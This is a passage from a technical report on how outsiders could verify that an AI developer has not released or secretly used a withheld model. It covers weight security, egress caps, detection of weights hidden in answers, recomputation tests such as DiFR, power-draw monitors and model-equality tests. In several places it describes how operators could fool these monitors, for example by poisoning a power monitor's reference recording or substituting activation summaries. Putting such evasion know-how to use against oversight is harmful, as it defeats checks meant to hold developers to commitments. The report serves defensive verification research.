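| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

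The last step is very demanding. The SL5 draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, several years to work, and up to $1 billion to spend. The draft is meant mainly for a developer whose models do nearly all of its AI research. Such a company would get a growing share of a model's value from internal use, so a withheld model could be a more attractive target than the products it sells.

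It is hard to say where developers stand on this scale. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had activated its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which include limits on outbound data. Despite the similar name, this level is part of Anthropic's own system and is not RAND's SL3. Anthropic did not claim that the protections would stop states that specifically target it. The speaker in *Security* says that developers' current levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". The SL5 draft, from March 2026, aims to enable developers to reach SL5 in 2028 or 2029, which implies that none had reached it. The draft thanks the heads or deputy heads of security at OpenAI and Anthropic for contributing, but says they don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

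Even if a developer did claim a security level, outsiders would need an agreed test to check the claim. So far, security levels are mostly developers' own assessments. The policy institute IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers, and argued that one would let companies credibly demonstrate their security to investors, insurers and customers. In February 2026, FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* analysed the gaps in existing standards, considering threats that included capable states and sophisticated insiders. The US standards agency NIST has since drafted preliminary guidance and took comments on it until 25 September 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The alert says the guidance's expectations may end up in federal purchasing requirements.

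A high level on RAND's scale also would not establish that the developer has kept every copy to itself, because the scale rates defences against thieves, and a developer with excellent defences can still give a copy to a partner on purpose. Nor does guarding the weights protect the know-how behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways this knowledge could leak, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. A rival that learned a training method this way would not have a copy of the model, so the developer's register would still be accurate. But the rival might need less time to build an equivalent, so withholding the model might delay it by less than the developer expected.

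### Limiting how much data can leave

Weights are unusual among valuable secrets because they are so large. An egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a protected system in a given time, takes advantage of this. If a connection passes at most 10 gigabytes a day, moving a 1-terabyte model through it takes at least

1,000 GB ÷ 10 GB per day = 100 days

The SL5 draft calls for hardware to enforce the cap at the boundary of each enclave, so that it works even when nobody notices the attempt.

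The transfer would take 100 days if the thief moved the weights uncompressed. Compressing each weight to half a byte, with some loss of quality, would shorten it to 50 days. If the developer kept full copies in four enclaves, each with its own 10-gigabyte cap, a thief who could reach all of them might take a quarter of the model from each and finish the uncompressed transfer in 25 days. The developer therefore has to consider the total that could leave all its enclaves and allow a generous margin.

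An egress limit also gives a verifier rare evidence that a full copy of the weights has not left over the network. Suppose the verifier has sealed the hardware and knows that the cap has held since training ended. After 30 days, at most 300 gigabytes can have left, less than a third of the uncompressed model, and the verifier can conclude this without relying on the developer's logs. After 100 days, the cap alone no longer rules out a full copy. The verifier could extend this period by measuring actual traffic, since a system that sent out only 1 gigabyte a day would take 1,000 days to leak the model. A network limit does not stop someone from carrying out a disk, which is why the SL5 draft also requires two authorised people to be present in the protected area and interlocking doors at every exit.

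The same cap would be unworkable for a public product. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, sends out 4 terabytes daily, which is 400 times the cap and four times the size of the model. The cap would allow only 2.5 billion tokens a day, but that would still give each of 5,000 employees 500,000 tokens, far more than a person could read.

A model with no outside users is therefore easier to guard against theft over a network. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce outgoing traffic further, such as removing a model's written reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or sending out combined results instead of every output. Staff can tolerate these restrictions more easily than paying customers can.

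The advantage depends on how the developer uses the model, though. Thiergart and colleagues say the approach works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. A company that uses a withheld model to generate training data might need to move terabytes of text to the computers that train the next model. It would then have to train that model inside the same enclave or find another safeguard.

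### Detecting weights hidden in answers

A developer that can't cap its traffic tightly enough can check what the traffic contains. An intruder who controlled the server running a model could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Simple filters can look for long strings of numbers or improbable text, but Rinberg and colleagues think a capable attacker could easily evade these filters. They designed a check that relies on how each word in a model's output is selected.

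At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks a token using random numbers. Those numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Someone who has the weights, the request and the seed can check the server's output by working out which token an honest server would have picked.

1. A gateway outside the suspect server records each request, answer and seed in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
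2. A separate, well-protected server chooses a random sample of the records, in a way that an intruder can't predict.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model on each sampled request and answer, and estimates how likely an honest server was to choose each token.
4. The security team investigates answers that contain too many unlikely tokens.

The trusted copy can process a finished answer all at once, whereas the original server had to write it one token at a time. Processing text all at once is typically three to ten times faster, so checking the answer takes less computing time than producing it did.

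Because of small numerical differences between computers, the checker sometimes has to accept more than one token at a position. Rinberg and colleagues use the number of acceptable tokens to calculate the most information an undetected leak could carry. If the checker would accept *A* tokens at some position, an intruder can convey at most log₂ *A* bits by choosing among them, which is one bit for two tokens and zero for one. In their experiments, only about 2% of positions had more than one acceptable token.

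The method was tested on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the information in the traffic could be hidden without detection, which would slow a thief by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through about 1 terabyte of daily traffic would then take over 200 days instead of about one.

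The false-alarm rate is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1% in their abstract and below 0.01% in their list of contributions. If the rate applies to each token, an honest 500-token answer would trigger five false alarms on average at 1%, while at 0.01% only about one such answer in 20 would trigger any.

In an October 2026 follow-up that shares an author with the original paper, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the obvious way to use the method as an alarm, which is to raise it at the first token the method classes as dangerous. The alarm was nearly useless, because it missed every leak by an intruder who didn't know the seed and, for all four models, flagged more than 98% of the honest streams of answers. The test was a little harsh on the original method, since Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine the evidence from many tokens.

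The new detector, which adds up evidence over whole answers, caught all the leaks by intruders without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms in the tests. Intruders who knew the seed could hide better. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the detector missed all of their leaks over 250 answers, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, moving a 1-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) would take about 267 trillion tokens. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day would need roughly nine months, and an internal model limited to 2.5 billion a day would need almost 300 years. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that such slow leaks could still carry small secrets, such as an encryption key.

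An outside verifier can't adopt the system unchanged, because it was designed to protect a developer from an intruder. It relies on the log, the random selection and the checking server all being trustworthy. If the developer is under suspicion, someone else has to control all three. The system also doesn't cover physical theft, or weights leaving by any route other than the model's answers.

### Keys that no single party controls

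If the weights are encrypted, the developer can guard a short key, typically 256 bits long, instead of a terabyte of data. The developer can then divide the key so that several people or organisations have to cooperate to use it. The SL5 draft calls for two authorised people to approve any operation on protected weights, possibly with each holding part of a key. At least one must be a custodian with the highest internal clearance. Both could work for the same company, however, so this protects the company from a rogue employee but doesn't stop its management from breaking a promise. An outsider would have to hold one of the parts to prevent that.

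The standard way to divide a key is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. If any two holders should be able to recover the key, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on that line. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, three holders get the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key. One point isn't enough, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key. To require three or more holders, the developer replaces the line with a curve that takes that many points to determine.

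Requiring more holders to unlock the weights makes theft less likely but loss more likely. Suppose five holders each have one share of the key, and each share has an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a year. If any three shares recover the key, the chance that a thief collects enough is about 0.12%. If all five holders had full copies of the weights instead, the chance of at least one theft would be about 23%. Requiring all five shares would reduce the risk of theft to about 3 in 10 million, but if each holder also had a 5% chance of losing a share, there would be a 23% chance that nobody could unlock the weights again.

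Divided keys work best for a model in storage. Running the model requires decrypting it, so a developer that runs it all day always has usable weights in its servers. Key-holders could release their shares only to chips whose attestation shows that they are running approved software. That would extend the protection to a model in use, provided the chips can keep the weights from the host computer, which current chips can't fully do.

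In escrow, an outside body holds a copy of the weights, or part of the key to them, on the parties' behalf. If the body holds a complete, readable copy, it can later compare it with a suspicious product, even if the developer has deleted its own copy. But that copy is one more target for thieves, and the commitment would have to make an exception for it. Holding an encrypted copy without the key is much safer and still preserves the evidence. The body could also hold only a share of the decryption key. If the developer needed that share to unlock its archive, it could not secretly return a shelved model to use.

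No frontier developer is publicly known to have given an outside body such a share. A body that agreed to hold one would need good security of its own and a procedure for urgent requests. More basically, somebody has to check that the developer erased the original weights, since it had them in readable form before encryption and could have kept a copy.

### Proving that a memory has been erased

Deleting a file usually removes only the record of where it is stored, and the data stays on the disk until something overwrites it. A proof of secure erasure gives a verifier stronger evidence that the data is gone. The computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed the idea in 2010 for small embedded devices.

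The verifier sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold, and the device stores it. The verifier then sends a fresh random number, and the device has to return a hash of that number together with everything in its memory. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that kept *k* bits of the old contents has no room for *k* bits of the new. It would have to guess the missing bits to return the right hash, with a 1 in 2^*k* chance of success. Keeping even 100 bits of the old weights would reduce that chance to less than one in a million trillion trillion.

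This works only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has. Solid-state disks, for example, contain spare capacity that ordinary commands can't reach. The verifier also has to disconnect the device from other machines, because another machine could store the random data and calculate the answer for it. Speed is a smaller obstacle. At 1 gigabyte a second, filling an 8-terabyte disk takes a little over two hours, and reading it back takes about as long.

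The technique isn't yet routine in AI data centers. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an article by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, lists proofs of secure erasure among the supporting technologies that some verification schemes need. It also lists memory wipes as part of the firm's current work.

Even a perfect proof covers only one memory at one moment, so, like a witnessed wipe, it can't show whether someone had already copied the weights to another disk.

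Destroying the encryption key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups and stolen disks. But it doesn't affect copies made while the weights were decrypted, and it fails if anyone has kept a copy of the key. An egress limit wouldn't stop someone from taking the key, because a 256-bit key fits in a short message or on a slip of paper. Under the SL5 draft, the chips' keys therefore stay in a separate secure component that the host computer can't read. A verifier who saw the developer set up such a system before training could have real confidence that the key had been destroyed, but one who arrived later would have to take the developer's word that no earlier copy of the key or the weights exists.

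## Checking declared computers and finding undeclared ones

A copy of the weights is useless until a computer runs it, so a verifier who can't be sure of finding every copy can also check the computers. Baker and colleagues divide this job into accounting for the work in data centers the verifier knows about and establishing that nobody has hidden any others. Most of the research so far concerns the known data centers.

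### One data center, step by step

Suppose a developer declares a data center with 1,000 AI chips and says the chips only run a public model for customers. Inspectors would first count the chips. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of a report by its employees Scher and Thiergart, describes visits in which inspectors would also examine the chips for tampering and install cameras. These visits could start almost immediately with existing technology, provided the operator lets inspectors in.

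The number of chips limits how much work the data center can do. In 30 days, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the operator's log accounts for 690,000 of them, the other 30,000 could have kept about 42 chips busy all month. Scher and Thiergart use the term "compute accounting" for an operator's attempt to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Under a ban on large training runs, 42 chips hardly matter. But a model the size of GLM-5.3 fits on ten, so ruling out even one hidden copy running all month would require the operator to account for more than 99% of the chip-hours.

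The verifier also needs evidence that the log is accurate. One source is a network tap, a device that records what passes through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable between a data center and the outside world. Each tap hashes the messages and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the operator stores the messages. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching messages for a separate, trusted facility to check.

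Taps at the data center's boundary make it hard to get the results of hidden work out unnoticed, but they don't prevent the work itself. This limitation matters less when verifying non-release, because someone outside the data center can't use a model inside it without sending requests in and getting answers back. The taps could still miss internal use that never crosses the boundary, such as a withheld model grading another model's training exercises.

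A dishonest operator might hide information outside the text of the messages, such as in the gaps between data packets or in spare header fields. The proposed device would therefore retime the packets and overwrite the spare fields with random numbers. Both sides would contribute to those numbers through a procedure that works like a fair coin flip, so that neither could choose them. The hashes would travel as light through a passive splitter, which would send the same signal to the operator and the verifier. The operator could then confirm that nothing else was leaving, and the two sides wouldn't have to agree on a processor that both trust.

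Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device is still a design, and it would depend on guards or cameras to make sure no other cable or radio link leaves the building.

The last step is recomputation, in which trusted computers rerun the sampled requests on the declared model and the verifier compares the results with the log. If the withheld model had secretly answered a customer's request, the public model would probably give a different answer. A verifier can also check training in pieces. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes rerunning one block of a calculation from its recorded starting values, so that several secure machines can each check different blocks.

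The trusted computers need a copy of any model they rerun. If they check the withheld model's internal use, they hold another copy of it that has to be guarded and should be listed on the register. Baker and colleagues' list of things that still need to be built includes small clusters that both sides can physically secure.

### Separating numerical noise from a substituted model

Honest reruns differ slightly because computers round as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order in which an AI chip adds numbers depends partly on how many requests it is processing together, which changes with demand. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model gave 80 different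 answers when it was sent the same request 1,000 times with random word choice switched off.

One different word can change the rest of an answer, so the verifier checks the operator's finished answer token by token, as in the test for weights hidden in answers.

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", measures how surprising each token is. A model gives every possible next token a score, *ℓ*. The server adds a random amount, *Tg*, and picks the token with the highest total. Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, and *g* comes from the seed. A verifier with the same seed gets the same *g*, so an honest disagreement can come only from small numerical differences in *ℓ*. The DiFR score of a token is

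(*ℓ* + *Tg*) for the verifier's top token − (*ℓ* + *Tg*) for the operator's token

If the verifier's totals are 5.02 for "cat" and 5.01 for "dog", and the operator's server chose "dog", the score is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the total for "dog" were 3, the score would be 2.02, and the verifier would have reason to suspect a different model or setting. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with results from machines known to be running the correct model and settings.

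Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights. They made small changes to the right model or its settings, which should be harder to detect than a completely different model. The method detected a version compressed to four bits per weight almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A cheat could pass a simpler statistical test by adjusting the temperature, but could not pass DiFR this way.

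The method worked less well when the honest examples came from different types of chip. For the largest model, ordinary differences between two Nvidia chips, the A100 and H200, hid a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Matching the verifier's equipment to the operator's solved the problem, as did giving more weight to rare, large deviations. One software package, even when used honestly, produced about as much noise as one of the deliberate changes, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. A written agreement would have to specify which chips and software are acceptable, or the operator could choose the noisiest combination and use the noise to hide changes.

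A variant, Activation-DiFR, compares compact summaries of the model's internal calculations and can detect four-bit compression from two tokens. But a matching summary doesn't show that the model wrote the text. An operator could have the withheld model write an answer, run the public model over it, and submit the public model's summary. This is a serious weakness for checking a non-release commitment, and the token test with a shared seed is much better suited to detecting this substitution.

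Most of the noise may be avoidable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that standard software gives bit-for-bit identical results when the conditions are the same. These include the chip type, the software versions, how the model is split across chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes during normal operation, and recording it takes one whole number per step. The exception was software for some compressed models, which adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the exact calculations of several Nvidia chips, though only for a model with 4 billion weights.

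With exact reruns, a verifier could catch some cheating that a statistical test would miss. If an operator slipped a hidden request into a batch with declared ones, the larger batch would often change the rounding in the declared answers. This wouldn't always work, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results. Batch size also had no effect on how the model processed inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens.

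### Evidence from the chips themselves

Unlike recomputation, attestation requires the verifier to trust the operator's chips, but it provides more direct evidence. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a private key stored on the chip. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. Confidential computing adds a protected area that is meant to stop the machine's operator from reading or changing a program while it runs. Nvidia already sells AI chips with these features. A developer could use them to show that a server had loaded the public model, whose hash the verifier knows.

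The verifier would have to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and the protection around the key. Anyone who extracted the key could sign false statements on another machine, and MIRI warns that current chips aren't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. A back door added in design or manufacture would be harder to find. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concluded that no single inspection technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Attestation also covers only the chips that take part, so an ordinary server in the next room could run the withheld model without signing anything.

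Other proposals put the trusted part next to the AI chip. In a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a secure processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. A surrounding enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The snapshots could be very useful for verifying non-release, because a running model's weights have to be in memory, and the secure processor could compare them with the declared model's.

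In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of chip-level monitoring in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. That time has passed, but chip-level monitoring still lacks basic parts. Kimpson, Baker and Graham write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that there are not yet any tamper-resistant ways to read a chip's activity, or any monitoring firmware that can attest to itself.

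### Power and traffic measurements

A verifier can measure a chip's electricity use by putting its own sensor on the supply cable, so the operator can't fake the readings with software.

Training has a recognisable electrical pattern because the chip repeatedly updates the model's weights, which it doesn't do during inference. Each update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current of one H200 chip while it ran 17 open models and 25 non-AI workloads. Using five-second recordings, the paper's classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

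Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. Even when the classifier had not been trained on a disguise, it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed a lot of ordinary inference with brief updates to a small set of added weights, and detection fell to between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule that detected the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. But the study tested only a few strategies, and an operator with months to experiment might find a better one.

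In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) describes a monitor that used recordings of GPU supply current from permitted work only and flagged anything that looked different. In a day of testing, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

A bad reference recording could make the monitor useless. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, though a verifier would at least notice that. Contaminating the reference with training was worse. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one form of hidden training completely. It still flagged openly run training, so a simple test wouldn't have exposed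 the fault. An operator might therefore need to run only 90 seconds of undisclosed training while inspectors recorded the "permitted" work to make the monitor miss that form of training later.

Verifying a non-release commitment usually requires distinguishing one model's inference from another's, which neither study tried to do. Other researchers have recovered details of a model's structure from a chip's magnetic emissions, so telling models apart may be possible. For now, power readings can help show that a data center isn't training a model, but they can't show which model it is serving.

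A meter can also limit the total amount of work, because every operation uses energy. The difficulty is that operations don't all cost the same. Suppose an operator declares 100 operations, and an honest operation might cost anywhere from 1 to 1.5 units of energy. The verifier has to accept a reading of up to 150. If the operator runs the declared work at the lowest cost, it uses 100 units and has 50 left for hidden operations. More generally, and leaving aside the limit on the chip's speed,

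hidden operations ≤ [(*r*_high − *r*_low) × declared operations + *s*] / *r*_hidden

where each *r* is an energy cost per operation and *s* is the uncertainty about energy spent on things other than computing, such as cooling.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on A100 chips. In the worst case, the readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster, less precise number format.) This is a cautious upper bound, but a schedule designed to cheat hid work equal to at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. When the verifier could rerun the declared work and impose the strictest extra conditions, the upper bound fell to 0.059. If that held for the 1,000-chip data center, up to 59 chips' worth of work could still be hidden, enough to run five copies of GLM-5.3.

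Network traffic helps distinguish training from inference because chips in a large training run exchange far more data than a finished model sends to its users. Scher and Thiergart suggest enforcing that difference. Groups of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections within the group but only a slow link to everything else, fast enough to send text but too slow to join a larger training run. This would do almost nothing to stop hidden inference, because with 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, each group could hold a dozen copies of GLM-5.3.

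### Six layers and two pilots

Each of these methods has gaps, so Baker and colleagues propose combining them. They describe six largely independent layers, any one of which could be enough to verify compliance if fully developed.

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The most detailed view of what a chip is doing | The verifier may have to trust hostile suppliers, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
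| Network taps and analysis | Some versions could work with existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Power or other physical sensors, with recomputation | Could work with existing chips | Needs trusted clusters and better estimates of how much power a task should use |
| Whistleblower programs | Fairly simple, with precedents in other fields | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
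| Interviews with staff | Fairly simple, with precedents in other fields | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | A state may be able to act alone | Other parties can't easily check the findings |

Combining layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each had an independent 60% chance of catching a violation, all three would miss it about 6% of the time (0.4³). But taps and power sensors might rely on the same guards and trusted cluster, so one corrupt employee could defeat both. Baker and colleagues expect that states will probably be able to evade the technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance sooner.

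Two small pilots are trying to turn the technical ideas into working systems. Amodo is building one that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200 chips. No results from it are public so far. (Amodo also hosted the chips for the two studies of electrical current, but those were separate research projects.)

In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the startup Lucid Computing describes a second pilot. Lucid will add a verification system to two servers, each with eight H100 chips, inside a government-funded research institute that uses its computers for real work. The system is meant to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model is loaded on them. The institute will plan attacks on the system, including forged attestations, false power readings, hidden network channels and physical tampering. Lucid won't review the plan beforehand.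 The two sides will agree on how to publish the results before testing begins, and they have promised to include failures.

Lucid hasn't reported any results yet. One of its targets is to estimate computing work from power readings to within 10%. That would be a useful start, but a consistent 10% error in a data center with 1,000 chips could hide the work of 100 of them. Lucid acknowledges that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that it can't check undeclared compute.

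According to Lucid, Amodo's own survey of the field found significant progress on the algorithms behind recomputation but much less on turning them into secure systems. The survey rated the security of recomputation servers, assurance that taps are correctly installed, and physical security as "not on track". Nobody had started adversarial testing of recomputation. No results from the pilots have been published yet, so the published failures come from laboratory studies such as Kimpson's.

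### Finding undeclared chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend finding undeclared computers by tracking AI chips rather than searching for secret data centers. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a verifier could record each chip at the factory and follow it from there. Sales records would show how many chips each buyer should have, and inspectors could compare this with the number they find.

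Small discrepancies would be a problem. If a company bought 100,000 chips and couldn't account for 0.1% of them, the missing 100 chips could run ten copies of GLM-5.3. The owner would have scrapped some because they were faulty or sold them because they were old, but others might have gone to smugglers. Rented chips are even harder to trace, because a sales record identifies only the cloud company that bought a chip. A customer who rented it for an afternoon appears only in the cloud company's own records.

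Chips could also help show where they are. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it and replies, and the verifier measures the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers from the server, because the signal has to go there and back. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area.

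Like attestation, this check depends on the chip's private key. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a device at the declared location and move the chip elsewhere. The check would also work only for chips with the necessary hardware. It would verify only location, so a chip at its declared location could still be running the withheld model.

Large sites are easier to find than small ones using satellite images and power records. A cluster of 20,000 chips drawing 700 watts each would need 14 megawatts for the chips alone, which takes substantial electrical and cooling equipment. Ten such chips would need 7 kilowatts, about as much as an electric shower, and would fit easily in an office. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements to the six layers. Intelligence agencies might intercept messages about a small hidden cluster or recruit someone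 who works there. Inspectors could visit the building, but they would need a reason to suspect that particular one.

### Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it

By a common approximation, training a model on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token. Producing one token with the finished model takes about 2*N*. Training therefore takes about as much arithmetic as producing 3*D* tokens.

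Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, using 20,000 chips for 90 days. With the same amount of computation, the model could generate 45 trillion tokens. If 5,000 employees each used 500,000 tokens a day, they would take about 49 years to use that many. Serving them would take only 0.5% of the training cluster's capacity, or 100 chips. The real number might be several hundred, because chips usually run less efficiently when serving a model than when training one. Serving a few users would take only enough chips to hold the weights, which for GLM-5.3 is about ten, or five with the weights compressed to half a byte each.

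Non-release is therefore harder to verify than a ban on large training runs. Breaking a training ban takes thousands of chips running for months, so the verifier has many chances to notice the purchases, the power use or the people involved. With a copy of a withheld model, someone could break a non-release commitment in an afternoon using one or two servers. Exempting small clusters makes sense for a training ban, but under a non-release commitment it would allow the whole violation to take place on exempt computers.

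Securing the weights inside a few closely watched data centers, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, would make the verifier's task much smaller. Chips without the weights can't run the model, so the verifier wouldn't have to find every group of ten chips in the world. It could concentrate its taps, inspectors and recomputation on the sites that have the weights. The search for undeclared compute would then matter mainly for copies of the weights that left before the monitoring began or got past it later.

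## Testing public products for the withheld model

Guarding the data centers that hold the weights achieves little if the developer sells the withheld model, or a derivative of it, under another name. An outsider with an ordinary account can send requests to such a product and read its answers. How much the outsider can learn depends mostly on having something to compare those answers with.

### Comparing the answers of two services

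The simplest test is to ask the product what it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied services that secretly swap one model for another, and tried this test on several open models. The answers gave at most the model's family and developer. Direct questions about size or compression succeeded less than 5% of the time, and a provider could instruct a model to claim to be something else. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of a version compressed to eight bits per weight were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

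Statistical tests do better because they compare many answers at once. The best known comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same 25 prompts to two services, collects about 10 answers per prompt from each, and counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Let *A* be the average number of matches between two answers from the first service, *B* the average for the second, and *C* the average when one answer comes from each. The distance between the services is

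*A* + *B* − 2*C*

If both services run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If answers from the same service match at 12 of 50 positions on average but answers from different services match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To see whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the distance is at least 6.

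With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across compressed and watermarked versions of five models. It detected a single pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were encyclopedia text. It distinguished most pairs of models every time, and close relatives in Meta's Llama family about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of distance to agents, but compares the tools they pick instead of the text they write.

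These tests are meant to catch a provider that sells something other than what it advertises, so a difference indicates cheating. Under a non-release commitment, a match between the product and the withheld model indicates cheating instead. Light further training is enough to make the two look different, so finding a difference doesn't show that the developer kept its commitment. Finding no difference would be strong evidence that it broke the commitment, provided the tester collected enough answers to distinguish the withheld model from closely related models.

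Either way, the verifier needs answers from the withheld model. Without them, an outsider can still compare a product's current answers with those from last month. This can reveal that the developer has changed something in the underlying system, but not which model the product now uses.

A developer might also pass only some requests to the withheld model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this. It uses the advertised model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer is, adjusts for factors that shift all the answers together (such as temperature), and counts the answers that still look out of place. With 200 requests, costing under $0.16 in service charges, the test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged services that used only the advertised model at most 6.9% of the time. Adapted versions of two older tests, including Gao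 and colleagues', never detected a 10% substitution in the settings where the study compared them.

The test needs only the public model's weights, so nobody has to make another copy of the withheld model. But for a closed product, the developer would have to let a trusted facility run those weights. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model at the same size. In one setting, the test almost never detected it at a 10% rate, even with 400 requests. A withheld model that shares most of its training with the public one could be just as hard to detect.

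### Marks placed in the model beforehand

A developer can make a model easier to recognise by training a secret pattern of responses into it, usually called a fingerprint. A fingerprint is of limited use if it identifies only exact copies. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) notes that TRAP, an earlier test of exact identity, misses fine-tuned and compressed versions of a model.

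Newer designs spread the fingerprint over many ordinary-looking answers. In *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), each query looks harmless, and the owner's fingerprint shows only when the answers are taken together. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) ties the fingerprint to how a model expresses itself on a chosen subject. It reports that the fingerprint survived fine-tuning, compression and distillation, including distillation in which only 5% of the data came from that subject.

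These methods suit a developer looking for a stolen copy. They are much weaker against the developer itself, which knows the mark and could build its product from a checkpoint saved before the mark was added. To rule that out, a verifier would have to supervise the marking and account for every earlier checkpoint.

A text watermark is a pattern in the words a model chooses as it writes. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the version the company adopted in August. When several next words would work equally well, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice, rather than an ordinary random number. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write the text. The watermark is weak in short passages, factual statements and code, where the model has few free choices.

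Anthropic plans to offer a detection service, but a match would point only to Claude in general. A match could identify a withheld model only if that model had its own watermark key. Anthropic commits in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 will support marking at launch. That doesn't clearly cover a model that Anthropic never launches, so a non-release commitment would have to require the watermark separately.

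### Detecting a distilled model

A student model trained on watermarked text can pick up a faint trace of the watermark. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) look for this trace using only the student's answers. They calculate how the weights of a small separate model would have to change to make those answers more likely. They do the same for the teacher's answers under the real key and under 999 decoy keys, and remove the changes that unwatermarked models also produce. The student's answers would line up best with the real key by chance in only about 1 in 1,000 tests.

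The Meta team distilled 1,200 student models from one teacher for each version of the watermark and tested them on mathematics. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the method detected 79% of the students when each watermarked choice depended on one preceding token, and 45% when it depended on three. An older test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Neither compressing the students to eight bits per weight nor further reinforcement learning affected detection much.

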